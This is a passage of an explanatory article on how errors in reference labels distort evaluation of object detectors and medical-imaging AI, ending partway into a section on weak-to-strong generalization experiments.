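Segment Anything drew most of the new outlines in COCO-ReM, so the dataset might reward detectors that draw edges the same way. Human reviewers can catch visible faults but may miss a consistent difference of one or two pixels, which can matter at the strictest thresholds. If a detector's mask for a 100-by-100-pixel square is two pixels too small on every side, the IoU is 0.92, which fails at 0.95. For a 40-by-40-pixel square, an error of one pixel on every side gives an IoU of 0.90.

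Segment Anything uses the same general type of image-processing network as ViTDet, the family that fell in the ranking, but it produces masks more like the query-based detectors that rose, so no one simple kind of similarity explains the changes. The human ratings support the view that its masks are better than a COCO-trained detector's, but they don't show that its edges are a neutral standard for comparing two other detectors.

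The conclusion that coarse masks lowered scores is therefore more certain than the exact size of the gains or the order of closely matched detectors. Researchers could test for bias directly by scoring the same fifty detectors on precise masks that people had drawn without help from a model.

### The 2026 relabelling of four datasets

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, concentrated on missing objects and used boxes instead of masks. They relabelled images from COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday scenes, and from Cityscapes and KITTI, which show streets. Their annotators worked in three stages:

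1. For each image and class, three annotators in turn marked objects with a point. Each saw the earlier points and added any that were missing. The instructions told them to mark doubtful objects too.
2. One annotator drew a box around each marked object, and another checked or corrected it.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". Their votes form a soft label.

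Experts then looked for missing objects and removed duplicate boxes, and ambiguous objects received more votes. Annotators spent 5,000 hours on the project. For the Cityscapes training images, they kept the original boxes and only added new ones.

To measure completeness, experts counted the visible objects in 600 random images from each dataset, or in all 500 validation images for Cityscapes. The table gives the share of those objects that had no label.

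| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Change | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation) | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The number of labelled apples in COCO rose from 239 to 1,186, and the number of carrots from 371 to 2,039. Many of the added apples and carrots had been part of a group, because COCO's original annotators were told to locate up to ten objects per class in an image and mark the rest as a "crowd" region. The 40% increase therefore includes objects the original annotators had covered with a group label and objects they had overlooked.

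This may also explain an apparent conflict in the COCO figures. If all 51,487 objects are real, the 36,781 original labels missed at least 28% of them, far more than the experts' figure of 13.1%. The experts may have treated a group label as covering its members, but Penquitt and colleagues do not say so.

Missing boxes were the most common type of error. COCO had 16,219 of them, along with 7,736 badly placed boxes and 254 boxes with the wrong class. Most of the missing boxes were for small objects. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had at least 80% of the votes, 2,685 boxes were missing, fewer than the 3,497 that were badly placed.

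### Remaining errors in the new labels

The 11 votes only help with objects that someone marked in the first stage. The original COCO labels included 3,057 boxes that had no counterpart in the new set. Penquitt and colleagues reviewed these by hand and judged that 2,037 belonged in the dataset. When they restored the boxes whose class a further vote confirmed, the share of missed objects fell from 6.1% to 3.6%.

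Relabelling improved the detection of objects but not the accuracy of their class labels. In samples of about 200 objects, experts found clearly wrong classes in 3.9% of the original COCO labels and 4.4% of the new ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The new reference labels can still be wrong.

Annotators also tended to accept the class that the system proposed during voting, which was the class under which someone had first marked the object. To measure the effect, the team had 11 annotators classify 1,000 objects from each dataset, and from each COCO category group, without a proposal, which took about twice as long. The table shows the average share of votes for the class that the system had proposed.

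| Objects | With a proposal | Without a proposal | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO kitchen items | 90.2% | 73.4% | 80.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 91.5% | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 88.8% | 82.7% | 88.2% |
| KITTI | 86.8% | 88.6% | 87.1% |

The bias was largest for kitchen items, where a bowl seen from above can look like a cup, and there was no sign of it on KITTI. The same tendency could affect people who review a model's proposals.

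For Pascal VOC, the correction halved the proposed class's share of the votes, then rescaled all the shares to total 100%. A class accepted by nine of 11 annotators fell from 82% to 69%, while one accepted unanimously stayed at 100%. This affects scores because the team's main comparison of detectors used only objects whose class had at least 80% of the votes.

The soft labels also let researchers compare detectors' probabilities with the spread of human votes. Average precision uses confidence only to sort detections, and across the models and datasets it had almost no correlation with how closely the detectors' probabilities matched the votes. A detector can therefore score well even if it gives a label for an ambiguous object a far higher probability than the share of people who chose that label. Training two detectors on the soft labels brought only small and inconsistent improvements.

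### Detector scores on KITTI

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on both the original and the new labels. Three were *open-vocabulary* detectors, which look for whatever classes a user names in words. The other three had been trained on each dataset's original labels.

| Detector | Type | COCO, old | COCO, new | KITTI, old | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
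| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | Open-vocabulary | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| RT-DETR-L | Trained on old labels | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Trained on old labels | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Trained on old labels | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first on KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues think its score rose because many of its supposed false positives were real objects that now had labels. They think the other three models' scores fell sharply because those models had overfitted to the original labels.

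Part of that collapse comes from a labelling convention. KITTI uses "don't care" regions to mark areas with unlabelled objects, as Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. The new labels include these objects, which account for 16,060 of the 22,710 missing boxes in KITTI. A detector that had learned to report nothing in these regions was following the dataset's convention, but this is scored as a failure under the new labels. The other 6,650 boxes are better candidates for label errors, although only 545 of them were for objects at least 40 pixels tall.

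Missing objects cannot explain the whole fall. YOLOv8-L's score on large objects dropped from 77.5 to 41.9, even though few large objects had been missing. Three other changes may have contributed:

- **Classes:** KITTI had no explicit labelling policy, so the team wrote its own after studying the dataset. Some vehicles that KITTI had labelled as trucks, for example, were buses.
- **Boxes:** the comparison found 7,167 badly placed boxes, equal to 18% of the original number of labels.
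- **Rare classes:** the number of sitting people in the validation images rose from 40 to 229. AP gives each class equal weight, so poor results on this one class can lower the average considerably.

Penquitt and colleagues do not separate these causes. Grounding DINO's score on large objects rose from 36.2 to 67.5, which suggests that the new boxes and classes are closer to what a detector would produce if it hadn't learned KITTI's conventions.

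The team also trained the three detectors on the new KITTI labels. Compared with training on the old labels, this raised their scores on the new labels by 27.5 to 34.1 points and lowered their scores on the old ones by 36.3 to 44.0 points. The two sets of labels effectively define different tasks, so a detector trained on one scores badly on the other. Showing which training produced the better detector would require a third, independent set of labels.

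The results for Cityscapes are easier to interpret because its labels changed less. Training on the new labels raised Faster R-CNN's score by 1.5 points when tested on the new labels and by 0.7 when tested on the old ones. Gains on both are better evidence that the detector itself improved. The other two detectors gained on the new labels and lost half a point or less on the old ones.

### Why COCO scores rose in one study and fell in the other

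All fifty detectors tested on COCO-ReM scored higher, but all six tested on the 2026 COCO labels scored lower. COCO-ReM mainly corrected the outlines of objects that the detectors had already found, and it added 3,908 objects. The 2026 study added 14,706 objects and scored boxes, for which fine outlines matter much less.

Adding objects lowered scores in both studies. In COCO-ReM, the loss was only 1.7 points, and better masks raised scores by more than that. Singh and colleagues attribute the loss to the larger validation set. The loss also fits the example of detector C, which gains credit for one new apple but loses recall for another.

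Grounding DINO's results by size fit this explanation too. On the new COCO labels, its score fell from 40.1 to 28.0 for small objects and from 61.1 to 50.3 for medium ones. For large objects it rose from 72.6 to 72.9. Most of the added objects were small, and the detector missed many of them.

Correcting the labels changes the ranking of two detectors when it shifts their scores differently enough to close the gap between them. COCO-ReM compared fifty detectors, many with similar scores, and better masks helped query-based detectors more than region-based ones. The 2026 study compared only six, and most were further apart on COCO. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, but two pairs of adjacent detectors swapped places on COCO. YOLOv8-L overtook RT-DETR-L, which had led it by 0.7 points, and YOLO-World overtook Faster R-CNN. On KITTI, relabelling raised the scores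 of open-vocabulary detectors and lowered those of the others, which erased even a 49-point lead.

### How many unmatched detections are correct

Penquitt and colleagues tested how often a developer would be right to give credit for a detection that matches no label, on the assumption that its label is missing. They ran Grounding DINO with a very low confidence threshold, so that it proposed almost anything that might be an object, and compared its unmatched detections with the label errors they had found.

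On COCO, only 2.1% of the unmatched detections pointed to a label error, although together they covered 98% of the errors. Most were low-confidence guesses. Of the detections above the confidence cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, 37.9% pointed to a label error, and together they covered 51.1% of the errors.

| Dataset | Correct among all unmatched detections | Correct above the best cut-off | Label errors found above the cut-off |
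|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2.1% | 37.9% | 51.1% |
| KITTI | 1.8% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 0.4% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | 28.1% | 43.8% |

Even these figures are favourable to the method. The team chose each cut-off using the known label errors, which a developer would not have. They also counted a detection as pointing to an error if its IoU with the corrected box was at least 0.1, which is enough overlap to guide a human reviewer but too little for a good detection.

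Confidence is therefore more useful for choosing which detections people should recheck than for awarding credit automatically. A reviewer of COCO would have to check about 48 unmatched detections to find one label error, but fewer than three if they checked only those above the best confidence cut-off. A grader that accepted every unmatched detection above that cut-off would still be wrong about 62% of the time.

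Methods designed to find label errors did not do better in the main test. One of them, ObjectLab, scores each image's label quality based on disagreements between its labels and a detector. On COCO, 34.5% of its proposals were right at its best cut-off, but they covered only 27.9% of the errors. Another method, MetaDetect, trains a second model to predict whether each detection is correct. In a test restricted to larger objects with clearer classes, it did slightly better than confidence alone on COCO and Pascal VOC, and much better on KITTI.

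Artificial errors can make such methods look more reliable than they are. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find label errors using artificial ones, which they made by deleting labels, changing their classes and adding false ones. They also released 459 real errors from Cityscapes. The 2026 relabelling found 5,249 missing boxes in the same dataset, though more than half were for objects under 40 pixels tall. In the 2025 study of KITTI, which covered only pedestrians, even the best methods missed up to 66% of the label errors.

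## Readers' labels, expert panels and biopsy in medical imaging

When a detector reports an apple that nobody labelled, a person can usually check by looking at the photograph again. With medical images, looking again may not settle the question. A pale patch on a mammogram, an X-ray used in breast screening, may be a tumour or ordinary tissue, and specialists who study the same patch can still disagree. The correct answer depends on the tissue in the patient's body, and some kinds of reference label come much closer to that answer than others.

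The table orders them from the most distant to the closest. A *reader* is a doctor who interprets the image.

| Reference | What it records | What it leaves out or gets wrong | How a better model loses credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mined from reports | Findings that a program extracts from a doctor's written report | Findings the doctor did not mention, and sentences the program misread | It reports a real finding that is absent from the report |
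| One reader | One doctor's judgement of the image | That doctor's oversights and habits | It finds something this doctor overlooked |
| A panel | A vote or consensus among several doctors | Oversights the members share, and anything the image does not show | It is right where most of the panel is wrong |
| Biopsy | A pathologist's diagnosis from a tissue sample | Disease in patients whom nobody thought to biopsy | It flags a cancer that no one sampled |
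| Later outcome | Whether disease appears in the following months or years | Slow disease that stays hidden, and new disease that began after the image | It flags a slow cancer that is still undiagnosed when follow-up ends |

Studies usually use both biopsy and later outcome. A biopsy result is more certain, but follow-up also covers patients who didn't have a biopsy.

### Reports and single readers

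Hospitals hold millions of written reports, so mining them is the cheapest way to label a large set of images. A crude program may find the word "pneumonia" in "no sign of pneumonia" and store the wrong label. A better program avoids that mistake but cannot recover what the radiologist left out. A radiologist who is checking the position of a feeding tube may see an old rib fracture and not mention it. If radiologists usually leave old fractures out of such reports, the omission is a predictable label error, like the unlabelled distant apples.

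Having one reader assign the labels removes the program's mistakes, but the reader's own mistakes remain. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) reports readers' accuracy on 257,671 Danish mammograms. The first reader flagged 63.7% of the cancers that biopsy confirmed at screening or within 24 months, a measure called *sensitivity*. Two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements reached 73.9%. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was almost the same, at 97.8% for the first reader and 97.9% for the two readers. A dataset labelled by the first reader alone would therefore have recorded more than a third of the cancers as normal.

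### A panel's grades for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to loss of sight. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. They look for signs such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to miss or mistake for dust on the lens.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared ways of combining several doctors' grades into one label. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they all agreed. This second, more careful judgement is called *adjudication*. Measured against the adjudicated grades, the individual specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and a majority vote of the three had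 caught 88.1%.

The majority vote still missed nearly one case in eight, about what would be expected if three independent readers each caught 78% of cases. The missed cases came to light only through discussion. False positives were rare, since each specialist had a specificity of 99%.

Some of the errors were also predictable. A separate panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and its majority vote differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 of them. A specialist who reviewed these cases attributed 36% to missed microaneurysms, 20% to artefacts and 16% to confusion between a microaneurysm and a small haemorrhage. Artefacts often come from lens faults or dust spots that recur in many photographs, so a model trained on such labels could learn to treat them as disease.

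The study also shows how a weak reference can hide a model's improvement. Krause and colleagues trained networks on more than 1.6 million photographs with unadjudicated labels. They used 3,737 adjudicated photographs only to choose settings such as input resolution. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at the 299 by 299 resolution of an earlier model, while it fills about seven pixels at 779 by 779.

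The measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For detecting mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC by less than 0.01 when the majority vote was the reference, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when adjudicated grades were the reference. The higher-resolution model was probably finding microaneurysms that the majority had missed, and being marked wrong for them. A developer with only the majority labels could easily have decided that the extra resolution was not worth using.

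Adjudicated grades also have limits. The specialists found the official definitions ambiguous in places and agreed on more precise ones during adjudication, so some of the changed grades reflect a new labelling convention. When grading swelling of the central retina, some had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head) and others only within one. The panel also saw only flat photographs, although diagnosing that swelling properly generally requires a stereoscopic image or a scan that shows depth.

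The model was also not usually right when it differed strongly from the panel. Its grade differed from the adjudicated grade by at least two steps in 56 cases, and in 53 of those it graded the disease as more severe. Krause and colleagues attribute this to their choice of a very sensitive setting, which suits a screening test.

### Lung nodules that four radiologists missed

LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of chest CT scans. Four radiologists marked each scan independently, then saw one another's anonymous marks and could revise their own, but did not have to agree. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016) describes LUNA16, a contest that used 888 of the scans. Its reference contained the 1,186 nodules of at least 3 mm that at least three of the four radiologists had marked.

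Another 1,104 nodules were each marked by only one or two of the four experts. The scoring program gave neither credit nor penalty for detections there. This simple rule avoids punishing a model where the experts are split, but it doesn't protect a model that finds a nodule all four overlooked.

To look for such nodules, the team averaged the probabilities from five systems and set the threshold at one false positive for every four scans, which gave 222 false positives. Research scientists removed those that were plainly vessels, ribs or other normal structures, and those beside an already annotated lesion. Four expert readers judged the remaining 127.

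| Readers who accepted the mark as a nodule of at least 3 mm | Marks |
|---|---|
| At least one | 108 |
| At least two | 91 |
| At least three | 69 |
| All four | 41 |

Of the 222 false positives, 69 (31%) were real nodules by the contest's own rule of three readers out of four. The true rate was therefore about 0.17 false positives per scan instead of 0.25. Most of the overlooked nodules were small or faint.

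The count of 69 may be somewhat high because the readers, like COCO's annotators, were judging places that a computer had proposed. But it leaves out nodules that both the computers and the radiologists missed. The readers judged only whether a nodule existed, not whether it was cancer.

### Pathologists also read images

A pathologist still has to examine biopsy tissue under a microscope, even though biopsy is often called the "gold standard". CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17 are collections of digitized lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, and the task is to determine whether the cancer has spread to the nodes. A slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, and the tumour may fill a tiny part of it. In one test, a pathologist spent 30 hours searching the slides and found 73.3% of the tumours, with no false alarms.

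Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images*, trained a network on small patches from these slides. The network found tumours in two slides labelled normal. The dataset's organizers confirmed that both labels were data-processing errors rather than misreadings of the tissue, and that the patients had not been affected. Liu and colleagues also found seven tumour slides with incomplete outlines.

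The network flagged the tumours in both mislabelled slides even though those slides were in its training set, presumably by applying what it had learned from the many correctly labelled tumour patches in other slides.

Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, later rechecked all 1,399 slides from the two collections. One pathologist relabelled the slides and a senior colleague checked the labels for consistency. The team first renamed files with "tumor" or "normal" in their names so that the old labels would not influence the new ones. They corrected labels and outlines and removed 49 slides, including 26 that showed the effects of earlier treatment and 12 that were partly blurred.

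The team then trained and tested 12 methods on the original CAMELYON17 and on the cleaned version. When the slides were encoded with PLIP, a common encoder, the AUC rose for ten of the methods, mostly by about one point or less. The method that had ranked first by F1 score fell to fourth, but its score varied by about three points between runs, so chance could explain the drop. Cleaning changed both the training and test slides and removed some hard cases, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the corrected labels. Removing doubtful slides also removes the cases where a better model is most likely to disagree with a reader.

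When the ordinary stain leaves a diagnosis unclear, pathologists in the Netherlands can also stain the tissue for the protein cytokeratin. This makes stray cancer cells in a lymph node stand out, so it is closer to direct evidence of disease than a second look at the same slide. The annotators in *Domain adaptation strategies for cancer-independent detection of lymph node metastases* (2022) consulted these extra slides where they existed. A model given only the ordinary stain can then be credited with finding a small tumour that a pathologist would have missed on that stain.

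### Verification bias

Doctors take a biopsy only when they suspect cancer, which creates *verification bias* in a dataset that records cancer only after a positive biopsy. Everyone the readers cleared counts as healthy, so a cancer that only the model detects is recorded as a false alarm, and the readers' miss never appears in the data.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) shows the size of the effect in 249,402 screenings from the same Danish region. The researchers ran a commercial AI system on the stored mammograms and compared it with the first reader. They counted both cancers found at screening and *interval cancers*, which are found after a negative screening and before the next one.

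| Cancers counted | Total | Flagged by first reader | Flagged by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,476 | 1,252 (84.8%) | 1,166 (79.0%) |
| Interval cancers | 557 | 39 (7.0%) | 126 (22.6%) |
| All | 2,033 | 1,291 (63.5%) | 1,292 (63.6%) |

The last row shows a tie because the researchers set the AI's threshold to match the first readers' sensitivity. The radiologists' own decisions determined which cancers were found at screening. With only those cancers as the reference, the AI would appear nearly six points worse than the first reader, and 126 of its correct findings would count as errors.

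A panel can also overrule a doctor who is right. For the 39 interval cancers in the first reader's column, one doctor had called the mammogram abnormal, but the suspicion was dismissed at the second reading, in arbitration or after further tests.

### Scoring against follow-up

Follow-up reduces verification bias because cancer that nobody suspected is usually diagnosed eventually. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney and colleagues (2020) compared an AI system with the original radiologists on American and British mammograms, scoring both against biopsy results and cancers that appeared later. The system's false positive rate was lower than the radiologists' by 5.7 percentage points on the American data and 1.2 on the British, and its rate of missed cancers was lower by 9.4 and 2.7 points respectively. The study could not have shown that the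 system outperformed the radiologists if it had used their own readings as the reference.

A larger British study from March 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, is a better guide to current systems. It used 115,973 mammograms from five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, and it flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. For every 1,000 women, it would have detected 9.33 cancers instead of 7.54, but it would also have called back 65 women instead of 55.

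Both sensitivities are far below the Danish ones, probably in part because of the long follow-up. The later a cancer appears, the more likely it is that it was invisible or did not yet exist at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even knowing that cancer had followed, they saw no sign of it in 82 cases; the other 37 cancers were potentially missed. A long follow-up therefore counts some cancers that nobody could have seen as misses by readers and models, but shortening it means that correct detections of slow cancers are recorded as false alarms.

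Follow-up can also give a model credit for a lucky guess. If the model marks the wrong spot in a breast where cancer later appears, scoring by whole breast counts the mark as correct. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) found five breasts, containing eight tumours in total, where scoring by breast and scoring by tumour conflicted in this way. The AI would have correctly called back all five breasts, but it would have failed to flag five of the eight tumours, and it had put its mark in the wrong place for four.

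### Disagreements that the readers won

When an AI system flags an examination as high risk and the radiologists do not, the radiologists are often right. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) took 129,385 screening examinations at a Norwegian hospital and studied the 5% with the highest AI risk scores, about 6,470 examinations. The full set included only 947 cancers found at screening or in the interval after it. Even if all of them had been in the top 5%, about 85% of the high-scoring examinations would have had no cancer.

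From the high-scoring group, the researchers selected examinations that both radiologists had called negative and whose patients stayed free of cancer through two more screening rounds, for up to six years. Two radiologists then reviewed these examinations. The original readers had been right in these cases, as far as up to six years of follow-up can show. The study cannot show how often readers are right about high-scoring examinations, because the researchers chose the cases by their outcome.

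A high AI score on an interval cancer is weaker evidence than it seems, as an earlier Norwegian study shows. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), the AI gave its top score of 10 to 122 of 305 interval cancers (40%) at the screening where the readers had found nothing. But it gave the same score to about 9% of examinations with a negative outcome, and in ordinary screening negative examinations vastly outnumber cancers. When the AI's threshold was set to match the first reader's specificity, its sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with the reader's 68.6%.

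The result was worse in an American study of women with earlier breast surgery or with biopsy clips, the metal markers that doctors leave at a sampled spot. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) examined 18 cancers that had appeared after a negative screening. The tool gave ten of these examinations an intermediate or elevated score, but only three of its marks were on the cancer, and seven were elsewhere in the breast. Eighteen cases are few, and scars and clips make these mammograms unusual, but the results are a reason to check the location of the marks before crediting a score.

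In some screening programmes, doctors review disagreements between the AI and the radiologists while this can still help the patient. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a set risk threshold then went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A cancer that only the AI had flagged could therefore still reach biopsy. Verification bias remains when the conference dismisses a finding, because those women get no further test.

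### The Swedish randomized trial

The strongest current evidence comes from the MASAI trial, which did not require anyone to decide who was right about any single mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to either standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening.

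In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious places for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which led the trial.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

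The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that AI support was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin set in advance.

Suppose the software marks a faint tumour that a typical second reader would dismiss. A study that grades the software by its agreement with two readers would count that mark as a false positive. In the trial, a single radiologist might call the woman back because of the mark and order a biopsy, and the tumour would count as a cancer found at screening. If the radiologist dismissed the mark and the tumour later became noticeable, it would count as an interval cancer against the AI group. In both cases, the woman's later diagnosis determines how the finding counts. The trial assigned women to the two groups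 at random, so the groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, and a difference between their totals reflects the reading method.

The method needs tens of thousands of women and about two years of follow-up. It evaluates a whole procedure and cannot supply the corrected label for each mammogram that training would need. It also tests radiologists working with the software, so if they wrongly dismiss the software's mark on a cancer that grows too slowly to appear within two years, the results will not show the mistake.

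### Cancers that would never have done harm

Finding more cancer is not always better for patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble in a woman's lifetime. Finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*, and it leads to surgery, drugs and worry without any benefit. A biopsy cannot rule it out. The pathologist may be right that the tissue is cancer, which makes the model's finding a correct deviation from the readers' labels, but the woman would still have been better off if the tumour had not been found.

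Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, which is calculated here as the number of screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. Based on the published rates, the AI group had about 338 screen-detected cancers and 82 interval cancers, while the standard group had about 262 and 93. If standard screening had found 65 more harmless tumours without preventing any interval cancers, its sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%.

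So the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the remaining 65 or so must mostly be of two kinds. Some are cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others may be overdiagnosed. The trial's results so far cannot separate the two.

Some evidence suggests that the gain included dangerous tumours. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that invasive interval cancers, which have spread into the surrounding tissue, were 16% less common in the AI group. The group also had fewer large interval cancers and fewer of the more aggressive types. If AI support had found only harmless tumours, the number of dangerous ones appearing later should not have fallen, although the numbers are small and chance could have contributed.

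The next screening rounds should help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If AI support mainly finds cancers earlier, and both groups are screened the same way next time, the women in the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find than the other group. Overdiagnosed cancers would not produce this difference. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Medical Dialogues that studies of later rounds would be needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks (*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*).

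Biopsy-confirmed cancer is an imperfect training target because it rewards a model no more for finding dangerous tumours than for finding others. Labels that record a tumour's size and type, or how the disease developed, come closer to what matters to the patient.

### Training on patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

One group of American researchers took the label from patients. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago from work on white British patients. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than others with the same grade. More of their pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the scale could leave out damage that hurts.

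Training a model on the radiologists' grades could not have shown which of these explanations was right, because the model would score best by repeating the grades. The researchers instead trained a network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They developed the network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

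Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on the pain scale on average. Comparing patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, or by 9%, while comparing patients with the same network score reduced it to 6.1 points, or by 43%. The standard grades had therefore missed visible features of the knee that correlate with some of the unexplained pain.

The network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did among Black patients alone, and within other groups as well, which suggests that it wasn't just recognizing a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting pain from that. The mix of patients in training also mattered. Networks trained on a diverse set reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the standard grade did, on average, while one trained on a set of the same size without Black patients reduced it 2.3 times as much.

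Reported pain is a noisy label because it depends on mood, work, sleep and much else that no X-ray shows. The network explained only 16% of its variation, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. But much of that noise is random and tends to cancel out, unlike the predictable errors that come from what a grading scale misses. The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network used, so a radiologist who disagreed with its score would have no particular finding to check.

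The choice of label could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. In a simulation where surgeons considered patients with severe pain and a severe score from the network, instead of severe pain and a severe grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from the operation.

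## Weak-to-strong generalization and students that outperform their supervisor

The medical studies needed a record closer to the truth than the doctors' labels to show that a model had outperformed the doctors. Researchers can also plan for this comparison in advance by choosing a task whose true answers they know, having a weak model label the examples, and training a stronger model on those labels alone. If the stronger model becomes more accurate than the weak one, they call the result *weak-to-strong generalization*. They withhold the true answers from the stronger model and use them to check which of the weak model's errors it copied.

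Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). In their experiments, a small model stood in for human supervisors, and a larger one stood in for future models whose work people will be unable to judge reliably. The language models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

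### Three models and one measure

For each task, the team trained three models:

1. The *weak supervisor* was a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on true answers. It then labelled examples that it had not seen.
2. The *strong student* was a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
3. The *strong ceiling* was the same larger model, fine-tuned on true answers instead.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares their accuracies on a test with true answers:

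PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

A student with a higher PGR can be less accurate than one with a lower PGR. In a side experiment on ImageNet, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of the photographs right. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. Another reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 41.5%.

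### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, which they converted to yes-or-no questions, a set of chess puzzles, and a reward modelling task. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies during training, and here it had to predict which of two replies people preferred.

| Task | PGR when the student simply trained on the weak labels |
|---|---|
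| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but most remained well below their ceilings. PGR rose with student size on the language datasets but fell with it on chess puzzles. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors left some chess students solving fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning.

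Increasing model size in smaller steps raised PGR on chess puzzles, especially for the larger students. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. The same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

For reward modelling, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies people had preferred. This made the relevant features easier to draw on and raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. The "true" answers in this task were human preferences, which can be wrong, so the ceiling was the measured performance of a model trained to agree with people.

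### Evidence that students copy errors

A student that reproduced every weak label would have a PGR of zero. The students did not reproduce all of them, but three measurements show how much they copied.

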